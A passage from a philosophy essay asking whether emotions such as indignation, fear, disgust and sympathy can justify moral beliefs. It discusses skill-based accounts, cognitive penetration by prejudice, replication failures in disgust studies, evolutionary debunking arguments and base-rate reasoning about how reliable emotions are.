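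1. the belief comes, in the normal way, from her doxastic competence; and
2. that competence is working on an apt emotion.

Ruth meets these conditions if she is good at responding to injustice with indignation and at judging what her indignation is about, and if she wasn't, say, in severe pain during the meeting. Moira meets them too. Gerald may be excellent at getting from his indignation to the belief that a servant has wronged him, but he lacks the generative skill.

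Carter uses an example of Greco's to defend calling the second ability a skill, even though someone whose emotions were always accurate would only have to trust them. A footballer who receives a perfect pass and taps the ball in deserves some credit for the goal, but he deserves none if he wasn't looking and the ball bounced in off his head. Similarly, trusting an accurate emotion can be easy and still be something the person does well.

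Carter also has to allow for mistakes. If Colin and the junior were rehearsing a sketch, Ruth's indignation was inaccurate, but her belief presumably still had prima facie justification until she found out. Carter says that competences needn't be perfectly reliable, so a justified belief can be false. However, he defines an apt performance in general as one that succeeds because of competence. On that definition, Ruth's indignation would not have been apt and her belief would never have had any justification. He needs the looser definition, on which an emotion is apt as long as it comes from a competence.

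### The scope of a skill

The generality problem arises again when we ask how broad a generative skill has to be. Harrison supposes that the dog expert's fear is accurate about dogs but useless about everything else, and that her other emotions are useless too. If the skill has to cover all her emotions, or even all her fears, her fear of a dangerous dog justifies nothing. Harrison also describes a man from a racial minority whose name people continually mispronounce. He is rightly indignant, but living among these people has also made him prone to misplaced guilt when he corrects them. It would be strange if his guilt prevented his indignation from justifying anything.

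Harrison therefore limits each skill to a type of emotion in a type of situation, and explains these limits by how people learn. The expert learnt about dogs by spending years with them, so her skill is with dogs. Harrison supports this with an experiment by Pollak and colleagues (2009), who showed children photographs of faces as expressions formed. Physically abused children recognised anger earlier than other children did, but were no better with other expressions.

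The experiment measured how well the children read faces, not how accurate their own emotions were, but it suggests that experience can sharpen responses in one area without changing them in others.

Learning can't be the whole explanation, because Gerald also spent years acquiring his indignation at servants. Harrison would say that Gerald hasn't *learnt* that answering back is unjust, since it isn't, but has only absorbed false beliefs. This is reasonable, but learnt skills then face the same difficulty as Echeverri's emotional dispositions. We could tell the good ones from the bad only if we already knew what is unjust.

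### Does the skill account combine both sides?

Carter keeps the reliabilist's link between justification and truth and explains why lucky accuracy is not enough. He takes much less from internalism. Moira does not need to know that she has either skill, and Gerald gets no justification from the way things seem to him. Carter acknowledges that his account is externalist and that people may be unable to tell which of their emotions are apt. This will not satisfy an internalist who wants Ruth to be able to vouch for her own indignation.

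The account also means that, under epistemic perceptualism, emotions no longer stop the regress of justification merely by occurring. Adam Pelser had defended the reliability of emotions on the grounds that virtuous people tend to feel the right ones, but Carter objects that this would give justified beliefs only to a virtuous few. Carter thinks the two skills he describes are more common, and compares them with understanding, which takes some sophistication but most people have about many things. This comparison shows that the skills could be common, but finding out whether people's moral emotions are accurate enough to count requires measurement.

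Carter sets aside whether emotions themselves need reasons, so he doesn't answer the objection from cognitive bases. He also doesn't show that feeling is necessary, because on his account the belief of Ruth's unmoved colleague is no worse than Ruth's if it also comes from a skill. But his account does better than either of its rivals on the narrower question of when an emotion can justify a belief, because its verdicts on both Moira and Gerald are credible.

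### What a detector of value would need

A dogmatist would say that any being, whether a person, an animal or a machine, is justified in its value judgments only if things seem good or bad to it, with the force that distinguishes a seeming from a mere thought, and it has no defeaters. A long record of correct verdicts would not be enough, because a being could produce them without anything seeming good or bad to it.

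A reliabilist would ask for a good track record of moral judgment, or at least a process that would produce one, over a range of cases specified in advance. Feeling would matter only if it were part of that process. The record would be hard to check, though, because a society of people like Gerald would rate all his judgments as correct.

Carter would also ask where the accuracy comes from. His test is to take away any outside help and see whether the being still responds correctly and draws the right conclusions from its responses. A child who looks at her father's face before deciding whether to be indignant may nearly always be right, but she has the generative skill only if she could be right without his help. She may well have learnt the skill from him, and it would still be hers.

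## What if prejudice shapes the emotion?

The hiring panel member who distrusted a candidate may have noticed something in how the candidate behaved, or she may have been responding to her own bias. The suspicion could feel the same either way. Philosophers discuss this problem as cognitive penetration, in which a person's prior beliefs, desires or expectations shape their experience.

Most of the discussion is about sight. In *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification*, Siegel (2011) imagines two performers looking out at their audiences. The vain one sees the faces as ranging from neutral to pleased, while the underconfident one sees them as ranging from neutral to displeased.

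Siegel counts such an influence as penetration only if the experience changes while the person looks at the same things, in the same conditions, and attends to the same parts of them. This excludes shifts of attention. Someone who learns to recognise pines may start looking at the shape of their leaves, so the trees look different to her, but a novice who looked at the leaves in the same way would have the same experience. The definition also excludes cases where only the person's judgement changes. After learning about pines, she might see them just as she did before but be quicker to believe that they are pines.

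Siegel leaves attention out to keep the discussion manageable, but selective attention can also mislead. Someone who could attend only to the angry faces in a crowd might see each face accurately and still badly misjudge the crowd.

### Jill and Jack

Siegel's main example involves Jill, who believes without justification that Jack is angry with her. The trouble comes in four steps:

1. Jill believes that Jack is angry, although she ought to suspend judgement.
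2. Because she believes it, his face looks angry to her when they meet.
3. She takes the look on his face as evidence that he is angry.
4. She becomes more confident of what she believed at the start.

Jill thinks she has checked her belief against the world, but her evidence came from the belief itself. Siegel compares this to gossip. Jill tells Jack a rumour, Jack forgets where he heard it, and a few days later he tells it to Jill, who takes his word as confirmation. In *An epistemic puzzle*, a later summary of her view, Siegel adds that anyone else who looked at Jack would see that his expression was neutral.

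Suppose Graham has picked up from jokes and headlines the belief that black men are dangerous. Late one evening, a black man he has never met gets into the lift with him, nods, and presses the button for the fourth floor. Graham is afraid, and on the basis of his fear he believes that this man is dangerous. He gets out early. Afterwards he remembers the encounter as one more reason to believe that black men are dangerous.

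Graham's circle is wider than Jill's, because he began with a belief about a group and had no opinion about this man. In a similar case that Siegel describes, some early microscope users who favoured the theory that sperm cells contain embryos claimed to see the embryos. Their general theory seems to have produced a particular experience, which then appeared to confirm it. Graham also makes his mistake harder to correct, because he gets out early and never learns that the man was only going home.

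Graham's prejudice might have distorted his perception, making the man's ordinary nod seem hostile. His fear would then be an understandable response to a misperception, and it would inherit the fault of that misperception, its cognitive base. Alternatively, Graham might have seen the nod accurately and been afraid anyway, in which case the prejudice affected only the step from perception to fear.

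### Why emotions are more exposed than sight

In 2014 the philosopher Jona Vance extended the definition of penetration to emotions. According to the definition, which Harrison quotes, an emotion is penetrable if two people can differ in what they feel because their cognitive states differ, when the same stimuli reach them, they attend to the same places, and their sensory and emotional organs are in the same condition.

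By this standard, penetrated emotions are very common. One person feels contempt for something that amuses another, often because the two believe or want different things. In Harrison's example, someone hurrying home for the last episode of a series gets angry with people strolling in front of him. By contrast, it is an open question how often beliefs penetrate sight, if they ever do.

Vance used emotions to support Siegel's verdict about sight. Some emotions fail to justify the beliefs people base on them because of how the emotions arose, and Graham's fear seems to be one of them. Vance argued that penetrated visual experiences are analogous to such emotions, so they fail to justify beliefs for the same reason.

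The argument makes Siegel's verdict on Jill more credible, but it is awkward for epistemic perceptualists who think that an emotion supports a belief just by presenting something as good or bad. If an emotion's origin can prevent it from supporting a belief, they have to look into that origin, and almost every emotion arises partly from beliefs and desires. Harrison considers the resulting worry that emotions are so open to outside influence that they are generally unreliable.

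*Against Emotional Dogmatism* draws a related distinction between emotion and sight. The paper accepts that emotional evaluations often persist whatever the evidence, but holds that this insensitivity differs from that of sight because it depends strongly on the person's own irrationality. If Graham still fears the man after learning that he is a neighbour and a nurse, that persistence doesn't make his fear more like the Müller-Lyer illusion.

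### Expertise and prejudice

Harrison replies that frequent penetration would make emotions unreliable only if most of it did damage, and some of it clearly helps. A radiologist's training may let her see a tumour in an X-ray that means nothing to her patient. Similarly, someone who knows how hard a piece of music is to play may admire just the performances that deserve it.

This is a good answer to the charge that penetration makes emotions generally unreliable, although a few cases where penetration helps don't show how often it does. It is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a particular emotion is reliable. Graham, for example, may think that he is streetwise and that experience has taught him whom to fear.

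Graham might differ from the radiologist because penetration does harm only when the penetrating state is unjustified. But suppose a trustworthy friend had told Jill that Jack was furious. Her belief would have been reasonable both before and after she saw him, but the look on his face would have added nothing to her friend's report, so it would be a mistake for her to become more confident. The proposal also has trouble with anxious or gloomy moods, which Siegel includes among the possible penetrators, because it is unclear what would make a mood justified. And if Graham had got his belief from a newspaper that had always been accurate about other things, the belief might have been justified, but his fear would have been no better a guide to the man in the lift.

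Harrison reports a different test from Jack Lyons, who thinks penetration does harm when it makes the perceptual system less reliable. Jill would have seen Jack as angry whether or not he was. Graham would have feared almost any black man who got into the lift, whereas the music lover's admiration depends on how well the pianist plays. Lyons's test seems better because it explains what is wrong with Graham's fear wherever he got his belief. But it brings back the generality problem, which arises for Graham's fear of strangers as it did for Gerald's indignation at servants.

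### Does the emotion count until a defeater appears?

A dogmatist can accept all this and still say that Graham's fear gave him some justification until he learnt where it came from. Siegel quotes James Pryor, a leading dogmatist, who holds that how people come to have their experiences is a separate issue from what those experiences justify them in believing. If some outside force gave a person the experience of seeing a red cube, she would arguably be justified in believing that there was a cube in front of her. Perhaps the same is true of Jill and Graham, even though the cause of their experiences lies in their own minds.

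Siegel answers that people are often responsible for what shapes their experience. We blame performers for their vanity and people who cling to a theory out of dogma. She describes Albert, who resents Bea's good fortune and wishes she had some flaw. He persuades himself that she is an angry person by wilfully misreading her past behaviour, and he looks forward to seeing anger in her face. Albert probably has a defeater, since at some level he knows what he is doing. But Graham may never have noticed that his beliefs affect his fears, in which case it is hard to find anything in his own mind that counts against the fear.

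*Experience and Epistemic Structure* distinguishes defeat from what it calls downgrade, a diagnosis it attributes to Siegel. If Jill's experience was downgraded, it gave her less than the normal support from the start, so no defeater was needed to reduce that support. If Graham's fear fully supported his belief until a defeater appeared, he was reasonable when he got out of the lift believing that the man was dangerous. If his prejudice downgraded the fear, he was not, even if he couldn't have known that it had this effect.

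Vance concedes that Jill has some justification for believing that Jack is angry, though it comes by inference and not immediately from her experience. Jill has plenty of evidence that things are usually as they look, so when Jack looks angry to her, she can infer that he probably is. Graham would need similar evidence that his fears of strangers are usually right, and he is unlikely to have it if he avoids the people he fears.

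The downgrade view therefore seems right about Graham, for much the same reason that it was hard to accept that Gerald's indignation justified his belief about servants. Like Carter's account, however, it will not satisfy an internalist.

### Experiments with weapons

Siegel says her examples probably don't occur in real life, but she needs only a possible case to challenge dogmatism. Psychologists have run experiments on the perception of threat to find out whether prejudice shapes people's experience in practice.

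In a 2001 study, Keith Payne briefly showed each participant a black or a white face, followed by a photograph of a gun or a tool, and asked which object it was. The study's two experiments had 31 and 32 participants, according to University of Trieste lecture slides. According to a summary by InThinking, which publishes material for teachers, participants who had half a second to answer completed 192 trials each and made errors on 29 per cent of them. They were more likely to mistake a tool for a gun after a black face than after a white one, but the race of the face made no difference to how often they mistook a gun for a tool. In a pilot without the time limit, the error rate was 6 per cent and race had no clear effect.

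These results could mean that participants saw a spanner as a gun, or that they saw a spanner and pressed the wrong key. In *Mental control and visual illusions*, Payne, Shimizu and Jacoby (2005) tried to determine which. In their first experiment, 33 white and Asian American undergraduates identified each object under time pressure, then rated their confidence in the answer at their own pace. A pattern of dots covered the object before they gave either response, so they could not look at it again.

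If the participants had suffered an illusion, they should have been about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Instead, their confidence closely matched their accuracy, and they "virtually never believed their own mistakes". In a second experiment, participants identified each object again without hurrying and could correct their errors.

So the weapon studies mostly show a changed response. They don't show a changed judgement, since the participants knew almost at once that they had pressed the wrong key. This makes the studies poor evidence for cognitive penetration, though the same mistake with a gun could still kill an unarmed man. Payne and colleagues allow that illusions and failures of control could both occur, and an illusion is probably more likely when someone glimpses an object in a dark street than when they see a photograph on a screen.

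The effect has held up well. Payne and colleagues report that two other laboratories found it, one of them with both black and white participants. In a later dissertation, Laukenmann describes it as reliably replicated but notes that researchers still disagree about what processes produce it.

### Experiments with angry faces

Hugenberg and Bodenhausen's *Facing Prejudice* (2003) comes closer to Jill's case. White American participants watched films of black faces and white faces whose expressions gradually changed. In the first study, the faces went from angry to neutral, and participants indicated when the anger disappeared. The second study reversed the order, and participants indicated when the anger appeared.

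Hugenberg and Bodenhausen also measured participants' explicit and implicit prejudice. Explicit prejudice is what people will admit to, while psychologists usually infer implicit prejudice from indirect tests, such as how quickly someone pairs faces of different races with pleasant and unpleasant words. Participants with more implicit prejudice were readier to see anger in the black faces, but explicit prejudice made no such difference. Neither kind predicted how participants saw the white faces, so the prejudiced participants were not simply quick to see anger in everybody.

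The finding fits the idea that prejudice changes how faces look, but doesn't prove that idea. Someone who reports anger early may see it early, or may need less evidence before she calls a face angry. She may also be watching the mouth while others watch the eyes, in which case attention would explain the effect. And because the study compared people who already differed in prejudice, some other difference between them could explain the result.

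*Look black in anger* (Hutchings, 2008) describes another experiment by the same psychologists, which tested whether a face's expression affects how people judge its race. Participants classified racially ambiguous faces as black or white. White participants with more implicit prejudice were more likely to classify a face as black when it looked angry, but not when it looked happy. This supports the link between race and anger in prejudiced people's minds, though here too the effect may be on how they classify a face rather than on how it looks to them.

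These findings bear on whether prejudice distorts the perception on which an emotion is based. None of them measures fear, and they leave open how often someone like Graham sees a stranger accurately and fears him anyway. In one way, it is easier to believe that prejudice has this second effect, because everyone agrees that emotions respond to beliefs.

### How to find out

Graham can't discover the influence of his prejudice just by attending to his fear, since a fear with better origins could feel the same. But he can examine the step from what he noticed to what he felt. Harrison discusses a proposal of McGrath's that suggests how to do this. Graham can replace both states with beliefs and ask whether the first would support the second. If an interviewer is suspicious because a candidate avoided the panel's gaze and talked too much, the corresponding beliefs give some support to the conclusion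 that the candidate is duplicitous. If she is suspicious because the candidate is a woman, they give none. Graham's belief that a black man nodded at him would likewise give no support to the belief that he is in danger.

The method depends on people knowing what they responded to, but an interviewer may sincerely cite a female candidate's shifty gaze when she would have overlooked it in a man. She can check by asking whether the same behaviour bothered her in other candidates, preferably using notes she made before deciding. She can also ask a colleague how the candidate seemed to him, as Jill could ask someone else about Jack's expression. This will help only if the colleague doesn't share her bias. Asking his friends about the servant wouldn't have helped Gerald, because they would all have agreed with him.

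Siegel finds it unpromising to say that people should distrust any experience that confirms what they already thought. People believe that they have hands before they look at them, and it would be strange if looking were then not enough to justify the belief. Graham has a more specific reason for caution, because his earlier belief had so little support. Apart from the frightening encounters, his view of black men rests only on the jokes and the headlines.

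Slowing down also helps, as it did for Payne's participants, but only when the person has perceived the situation correctly and needs time to act on it. Resolving to ignore race may make the bias worse. In *Best laid plans* (2002), Payne, Lambert and Jacoby found that drawing participants' attention to race in the weapon task increased the influence of the stereotype, even when they meant to avoid it.

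Withholding the information that could trigger the prejudice is often more effective. Siegel mentions studies in which the statistician who interprets the data doesn't know which hypothesis the data are supposed to test. A hiring panel can read applications with the names removed. Graham can't do this with strangers in a lift, but he can stop getting out early, and over many uneventful rides he may learn how seldom his fear is right.

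## How reliably do emotions detect moral wrongs?

Graham can test his fear of strangers by staying in the lift, but Ruth can't test her indignation this way. To measure how reliable it is, someone would have to compare her reactions with a list of unjust acts drawn up without relying on anybody's sense of injustice, and there is no generally accepted list of that kind.

Psychologists therefore usually measure instead whether people's moral reactions change with features that everyone agrees are irrelevant. *Emotions reflection and moral agency* (Mackenzie, 2010) mentions the well-known claim that people who have just found a dime are more willing to help others. The method is like testing bathroom scales by standing on them twice. Different readings show that the scales are faulty, even if you don't know your weight, but matching readings could both be five kilos out. Similarly, Gerald's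 indignation at servants might be perfectly steady and still be mistaken.

### Disgust

Moral psychologists have run more of these tests on disgust than on any other emotion. Disgust is convenient because people can feel it without thinking that anyone has done wrong. Anger usually comes with the thought of an offence, so an experimenter who made people angry would not know whether the feeling or the thought had affected their verdicts.

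*Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, 2008) reports four experiments in which people judged moral transgressions while feeling unrelated disgust. Some smelled a foul novelty spray, some sat at a filthy desk, some recalled a disgusting experience, and some watched a film clip of a man searching a filthy public toilet. Disgusted participants judged the transgressions more harshly than the others did, although in the last three experiments this was true only of those who paid close attention to their own bodily states. If a bad smell can make an act seem worse, moral feelings look like poor evidence of how wrong the act is.

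Later attempts to find the effect mostly failed. In a companion study, also from 2008, Schnall, Benton and Harvey found that people who washed their hands after the film clip judged less harshly, apparently because washing relieved the disgust. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated that study in 2014, with enough participants to have a 99 per cent chance of detecting the original effect, and found that washing made no difference. In *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* (2016), Johnson and colleagues tested 1,412 people and found that disgust did not make their judgements harsher, however sensitive they were to their bodily states.

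Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished. They measured disgust's effect on moral judgment as *d*, the difference between the disgusted and control groups' average verdicts in standard deviations. Overall *d* was 0.11 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.19), which means that a randomly chosen disgusted participant would be harsher than a randomly chosen control participant about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The published studies averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, which suggests that journals had favoured positive results. After correction for this, the estimate fell to −0.01.

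They also think that even 0.11 is probably too high. Someone who has to work at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and people who watch the film clip may disapprove of the man in it, who is looking for his drugs. In either case they would already be inclined to disapprove, and disgust might have little to do with their moral judgments.

Tastes and smells seemed to be an exception because they had a clearer effect than pictures or memories, but much of that impression came from an experiment whose result was not reproduced in a larger replication. In the 2011 experiment, by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz, 57 people drank a bitter herbal tonic, fruit punch or water and then judged six stories. The bitter drink made verdicts much harsher, with a *d* of 1.09 against water and 1.22 against punch. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory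 disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 participants. The stories included a man who eats his dead dog and a politician who takes bribes. Participants found the bitter drink disgusting, but their average rating of wrongness after drinking it was 70.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 68.9 after water and 71.3 after punch.

These failures remove one objection to trusting emotions about morality. Critics had used the disgust experiments to argue that a bad smell in the room distorts moral feeling, but disgust from an unrelated source now seems to have little or no effect on people's moral judgments.

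The failures are also a problem for perceptualists. As Landy and Goodwin point out, the disgust experiments were arguably the best evidence that emotions cause moral judgements. If emotions have little influence on moral judgement, they rarely inform it or corrupt it. A perceptualist can reply that an emotion supports beliefs about its own object, so it fits her theory if people's disgust at a bin doesn't affect their view of a politician. The experiments don't show what happens when the emotion is about the act being judged.

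Other evidence suggests that disgust is a poor guide to wrongdoing because it mainly responds to possible infection. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, people mostly associated disgust with signs of infection, even when the conduct was good, as when a nurse changes an elderly patient's soiled sheets. Once the researchers separated immorality from infection, its link with disgust largely disappeared. Of the negative emotions they studied, anger had the strongest association with judgements of immorality. This doesn't make anger accurate, since people may be angry at the wrong things and call them immoral for that reason. But it suggests that findings about disgust may not apply to Ruth's indignation.

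Even if a passing smell doesn't affect moral judgment, how easily a person is disgusted may. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found that those who are more easily disgusted tend to condemn more, with a correlation of 0.23. Someone's verdict on an act shouldn't depend on how squeamish she is, but the correlation doesn't show that squeamishness causes the condemnation. Landy and Goodwin note about earlier findings of this kind that morally strict people may notice more dirt, or that political conservatism may contribute to both traits.

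### Identifiable victims and partiality

Critics of sympathy make a different objection, that it goes to whoever is most vivid. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave people five dollars for completing a survey and then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. In one experiment, people who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. People who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

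Later estimates of this effect are also smaller. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis found an average correlation of only 0.05 between having an identifiable victim and helping. In 2023 Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated two of the 2007 experiments with about a thousand participants and found no effect. Their donations were hypothetical, though, so their result is weaker evidence against the original than a replication with real money would be.

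Even if the effect is real, people were right to feel sympathy for Rokia, because her hunger was a reason to help her. Their mistake was feeling so little for the others. Emotions can go wrong by being absent as well as by being misplaced, and a theory on which people learn about value by feeling has to count both kinds of error.

Batson and colleagues tested whether empathy leads people to treat others unfairly. In one experiment in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), 60 students heard an interview with Sheri, a terminally ill ten-year-old on a waiting list for help from a charity. They could move her ahead of children who were needier or had waited longer. Of those told to imagine how Sheri felt, 73 per cent moved her up, compared with 33 per cent of those told to remain objective.

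The result shows that empathy can make people act unfairly, but it is less clear that empathy misled them about what was fair. In the paper's other experiment, participants who favoured the person they felt for still agreed that doing so was less fair and less moral, so they seem to have been knowingly partial. Their empathy may have been accurate about one person's need without giving them any sense of how it compared with other people's. Someone deciding which child on the list should go first needs that comparison, and feeling for one child is a bad way to get it.

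### The evolutionary debunking argument

Emotions could be steady and impartial and still be wrong if whatever produced them had no connection with moral truth. The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have argued that some moral emotions lack this connection because of how they evolved.

Their main example involves a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people think it is permissible to divert the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person, but wrong to stop it by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. When Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains in 2001, cases like the footbridge produced more activity in regions associated with emotion than cases like the side track. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer suggests that our ancestors evolved a strong aversion to violence at close quarters because it was the only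 kind they knew, but no such aversion to killing by pulling a switch. He thinks that how long a way of killing has existed doesn't matter morally, and concludes that we should discount the aversion and save the five.

The general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection gave people certain emotional dispositions because these helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce.
2. It would have done so whether or not the moral beliefs based on those emotions were true.
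3. So if those beliefs are true, this is a matter of luck.
4. Anyone who learns this has a defeater for those beliefs.

I think the best reply comes from Selim Berker's *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). To discount the aversion to pushing, Singer has to assume that the difference between pushing a man and pulling a switch is morally irrelevant, which he can't establish from evolutionary history. If he is right, he can discount the aversion without appealing to evolution, and if he is wrong, the aversion may be responding to something that matters. Singer's argument therefore depends on the kind of moral judgement that was in dispute.

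The argument also applies to more emotions than Singer wants it to. Concern about suffering presumably evolved too, so if an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit an emotion, it discredits the concern that makes people want to save the five. Singer answers that impartial concern comes from reason, since evolution would have favoured concern for one's own relatives and group. But the capacity to reason also evolved, so he would have to explain why it gives access to moral truth when emotion does not.

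This reply works against the selective argument, which targets only some emotions. It doesn't refute the claim that evolution undermines every moral belief. But that claim applies just as much to moral beliefs formed without emotion. If it is true, Ruth's unmoved colleague knows no more about Colin's conduct than Ruth does.

### Base rates

Suppose Ruth's indignation does respond to injustice, but imperfectly. How often it is right depends partly on how common injustice is. In an invented example, Ruth hears of 1,000 acts, of which 100 are wrong. She is indignant at 80 per cent of the wrong acts and 20 per cent of the innocent ones.

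If Ruth believed her indignation every time, most of her beliefs about wrongdoing would be false, even though it sounds like a fairly good detector. She is indignant at 80 per cent of the 100 wrongs, which is 80 acts, and at 20 per cent of the 900 innocent acts, which is 180. She is therefore right in 80 of 260 cases, or about 31 per cent.

Now suppose she learns to notice signs that her indignation may be misplaced, and withholds judgement when she sees one. She then trusts her indignation at only 70 per cent of the wrongs and 5 per cent of the innocent acts.

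| Invented example | Wrongs she believes are wrong (of 100) | Innocent acts she believes are wrong (of 900) | Share of her beliefs that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth trusts every indignation | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Ruth heeds warning signs | 70 | 45 | 61% |

Because she is more cautious, she misses ten more wrongs but makes 135 fewer false accusations. She uses her emotions better, although they are as unreliable as before.

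### Hutton on unreliable emotions

In *Unreliable Emotions and Ethical Knowledge*, Hutton (2025) defends emotion-based moral knowledge while accepting that emotions often mislead people. Someone raised in a homophobic society, for instance, may feel indignant at two men kissing, and a hangover or a noisy lawnmower can make an innocuous remark seem offensive. Hutton also accepts that knowledge requires a reliable way of forming beliefs, but he argues that a person's habit of forming moral beliefs can be reliable even if their emotions are not.

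He begins with an example about eyesight. Amina and Saira both see accurately 99 per cent of the time by day and 50 per cent at night. Amina always believes her eyes, so 74.5 per cent of her beliefs are true if she has as many visual experiences at night as by day. Saira withholds judgement at night, so 99 per cent of her beliefs are true.

For emotions, the equivalent of darkness is any cue that accompanies misplaced emotions more often than fitting ones. Hutton lists five kinds:

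- a negative emotion about the emotion, such as embarrassment at one's own indignation;
- a feeling of doubt or hesitation;
- a mood that makes no sense to the person who has it, such as waking up irritable for no reason;
- a conflict with other beliefs, as when Ruth sees no relevant difference between Colin's joke and one she thought harmless last week;
- other people's reactions.

A bad mood does not always indicate that something is wrong. Hutton describes a backpacker who feels ill at ease after being robbed and cheated. His mood makes sense to him, and it may make his suspicions more accurate if the place really is hostile.

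The cues can themselves be fallible. In another of Hutton's examples, 80 per cent of Amina's ethical emotions are fitting. She feels embarrassed or otherwise bad about one emotion in five, and 80 per cent of those are misplaced. If she sets aside the emotions she feels bad about, then out of 1,000 emotions she is left with 760 true beliefs and 40 false ones, so she is right 95 per cent of the time. If she also heeds her feelings of doubt, which are equally fallible, the figure rises to 98.9 per cent. Hutton says that when this habit explains why she has reached the truth, her belief is knowledge, much as a gardener can know that a flower is a fuchsia although she misidentifies one or two flowers in a hundred.

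The reasoning is sound, but the figures are optimistic. Amina's emotions are right 80 per cent of the time to begin with. Ruth is indignant at 80 per cent of wrongs, but her indignation is right only 31 per cent of the time. If she had Amina's embarrassment, which catches four in five misplaced emotions and wrongly rejects one in twenty fitting ones, her indignation would be right about 68 per cent of the time. If she also had Amina's doubts, that would rise to about 91 per cent.

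That last improvement depends on the two cues failing independently. Embarrassment misses 40 of Amina's misplaced emotions, and on Hutton's figures doubt catches 32 of these, the same proportion as it catches of the others. In real people, whatever stops someone from being embarrassed by an emotion will often stop her from doubting it too. If doubt caught only 8 of the 40, Amina would still be right about 96 per cent of the time, but Ruth only about 72 per cent. Hutton makes a similar assumption about other people. If two friends each have an independent 95 per cent chance of noticing that an emotion is misplaced, at least one of them will notice 99.75 per cent of the time, but their chances aren't independent if they share a prejudice.

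Withholding judgement also doesn't help a person detect wrongs they feel nothing about. In the invented example, Ruth feels nothing about 20 of the 100 wrongs, and embarrassment or doubt about her emotions will not reveal them. Hutton's method could have stopped a donor from overrating Rokia's claim, but it could not have made him care about the millions in the statistics. Similarly, when Small and colleagues told participants about the identifiable victim effect before asking for money, donations to Rokia fell, but donations in response to the statistics did not rise.

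### Is the skill common enough?

Hutton thinks that many people already have much of the skill he describes. People often sleep on a decision when they are in an odd mood, and someone who is embarrassed by her own indignation is less likely to act on it. He doesn't claim that everyone has this skill. People who ignore the cues gain no moral knowledge from their emotions, and neither do people whose misplaced emotions come without cues or whose emotions are badly wrong to begin with. Gerald is presumably one of them, since he is proud of his indignation, and his beliefs and friends all support it.

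There is little evidence on whether ordinary people have enough of the skill. Two of the disgust studies that Landy and Goodwin review look encouraging. In one, disgust affected the moral judgements only of people who were bad at telling their emotions apart. In the other, it affected only people who scored low on mindfulness, or awareness of the present moment. That is roughly what Hutton would predict. But if disgust has no overall effect, a difference between subgroups may well be due to chance, and Landy and Goodwin found too few such studies to analyse. In most of Schnall and colleagues' earlier experiments, disgust most affected people who attended closely to their bodies, which is closer to the opposite pattern.

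The drinks experiment probably doesn't show that people correct for disgust when they notice its influence. Among participants who had not guessed the experiment's purpose, Ghelfi and colleagues found harsher verdicts after the bitter drink than after water (72.4 against 67.9). They found no such effect among participants who had at least partly guessed it. But those who had not guessed were just as harsh after fruit punch as after the bitter drink, so disgust probably had no influence to correct for. Participants also rated their drinks before being asked to guess the purpose, and the rating may have given it away.

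Training in ethics doesn't obviously help either. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025) reports that a cleanliness manipulation in a 2013 study shifted the moral ratings of philosophers as well as students, though not always in the same direction. Given the problems with the disgust experiments, one such study is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that experts are immune.

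Most people probably have a modest form of this skill, since almost everyone has learnt to distrust their temper when they are tired. Hutton needs more than that if people's emotions are as inaccurate as Ruth's in the example. He needs cues that let people recognise most of their misplaced emotions, including those that come from prejudice, about which people often feel neither doubt nor embarrassment. Nobody seems to have measured how many they recognise this way. Researchers could start with accusations that later prove false and record who was indignant at the time, who had misgivings, and whether those with misgivings held back.

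## Can moral value be recognised without emotion?

The colleague who heard Colin's mocking voice and felt nothing still said that Colin had acted wrongly. If he knew this without relying on emotion, then emotion is at most one source of moral knowledge, and its unreliability matters less. He might have perceived the wrong calmly or worked it out from moral principles.

### Perceiving what makes an act wrong

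Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, argues that people can perceive wrongs without emotion. He distinguishes perceiving a wrong act from perceiving its wrongness. A dog could watch Colin mock the junior without perceiving that anything was wrong. Something always makes a wrong act wrong, such as its being a lie or a stabbing. Audi thinks people perceive the wrongness by perceiving these features, much as they see a tree by seeing its shape and the colour of its leaves. They usually need some background knowledge. Someone who watches a man slash a car's tyres will see a wrong only if she knows that the car isn't his and has some idea of why that matters.

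Audi thinks that someone who perceives a wrong has a sense of wrongness that is bound up with what she sees or hears. He doesn't expect this experience to resemble a picture, because wrongness has no colour or shape. If a man deliberately spills hot tea on his wife's hand, an onlooker may feel revulsion. If a clinic gives medicine to the boys with an infection but not to the girls, she may just feel that the treatment doesn't fit the situation. Audi says that this sense may or may not be emotional, so Ruth's colleague could have had it and stayed calm.

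Pekka Väyrynen has objected that such experiences depend on beliefs the perceiver already has. Perhaps the colleague believed before the meeting that it is wrong to humiliate people who can't answer back. He recognised what Colin was doing as humiliation and inferred that it was wrong, so quickly that he didn't notice the inference. In that case he perceived only the humiliation, and his judgement that it was wrong is no better supported than the belief it came from.

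Audi replies that a belief isn't the product of inference just because the person *could* have inferred it. When a guest carelessly breaks a valuable platter and the host goes red and shouts, the other guests see that he is furious without inferring it. Their brains process a lot of information, but Audi denies that all such processing is inference. He adds that a child who sees a stabbing may have grounds for thinking the attacker is doing wrong before she has any general belief about stabbings.

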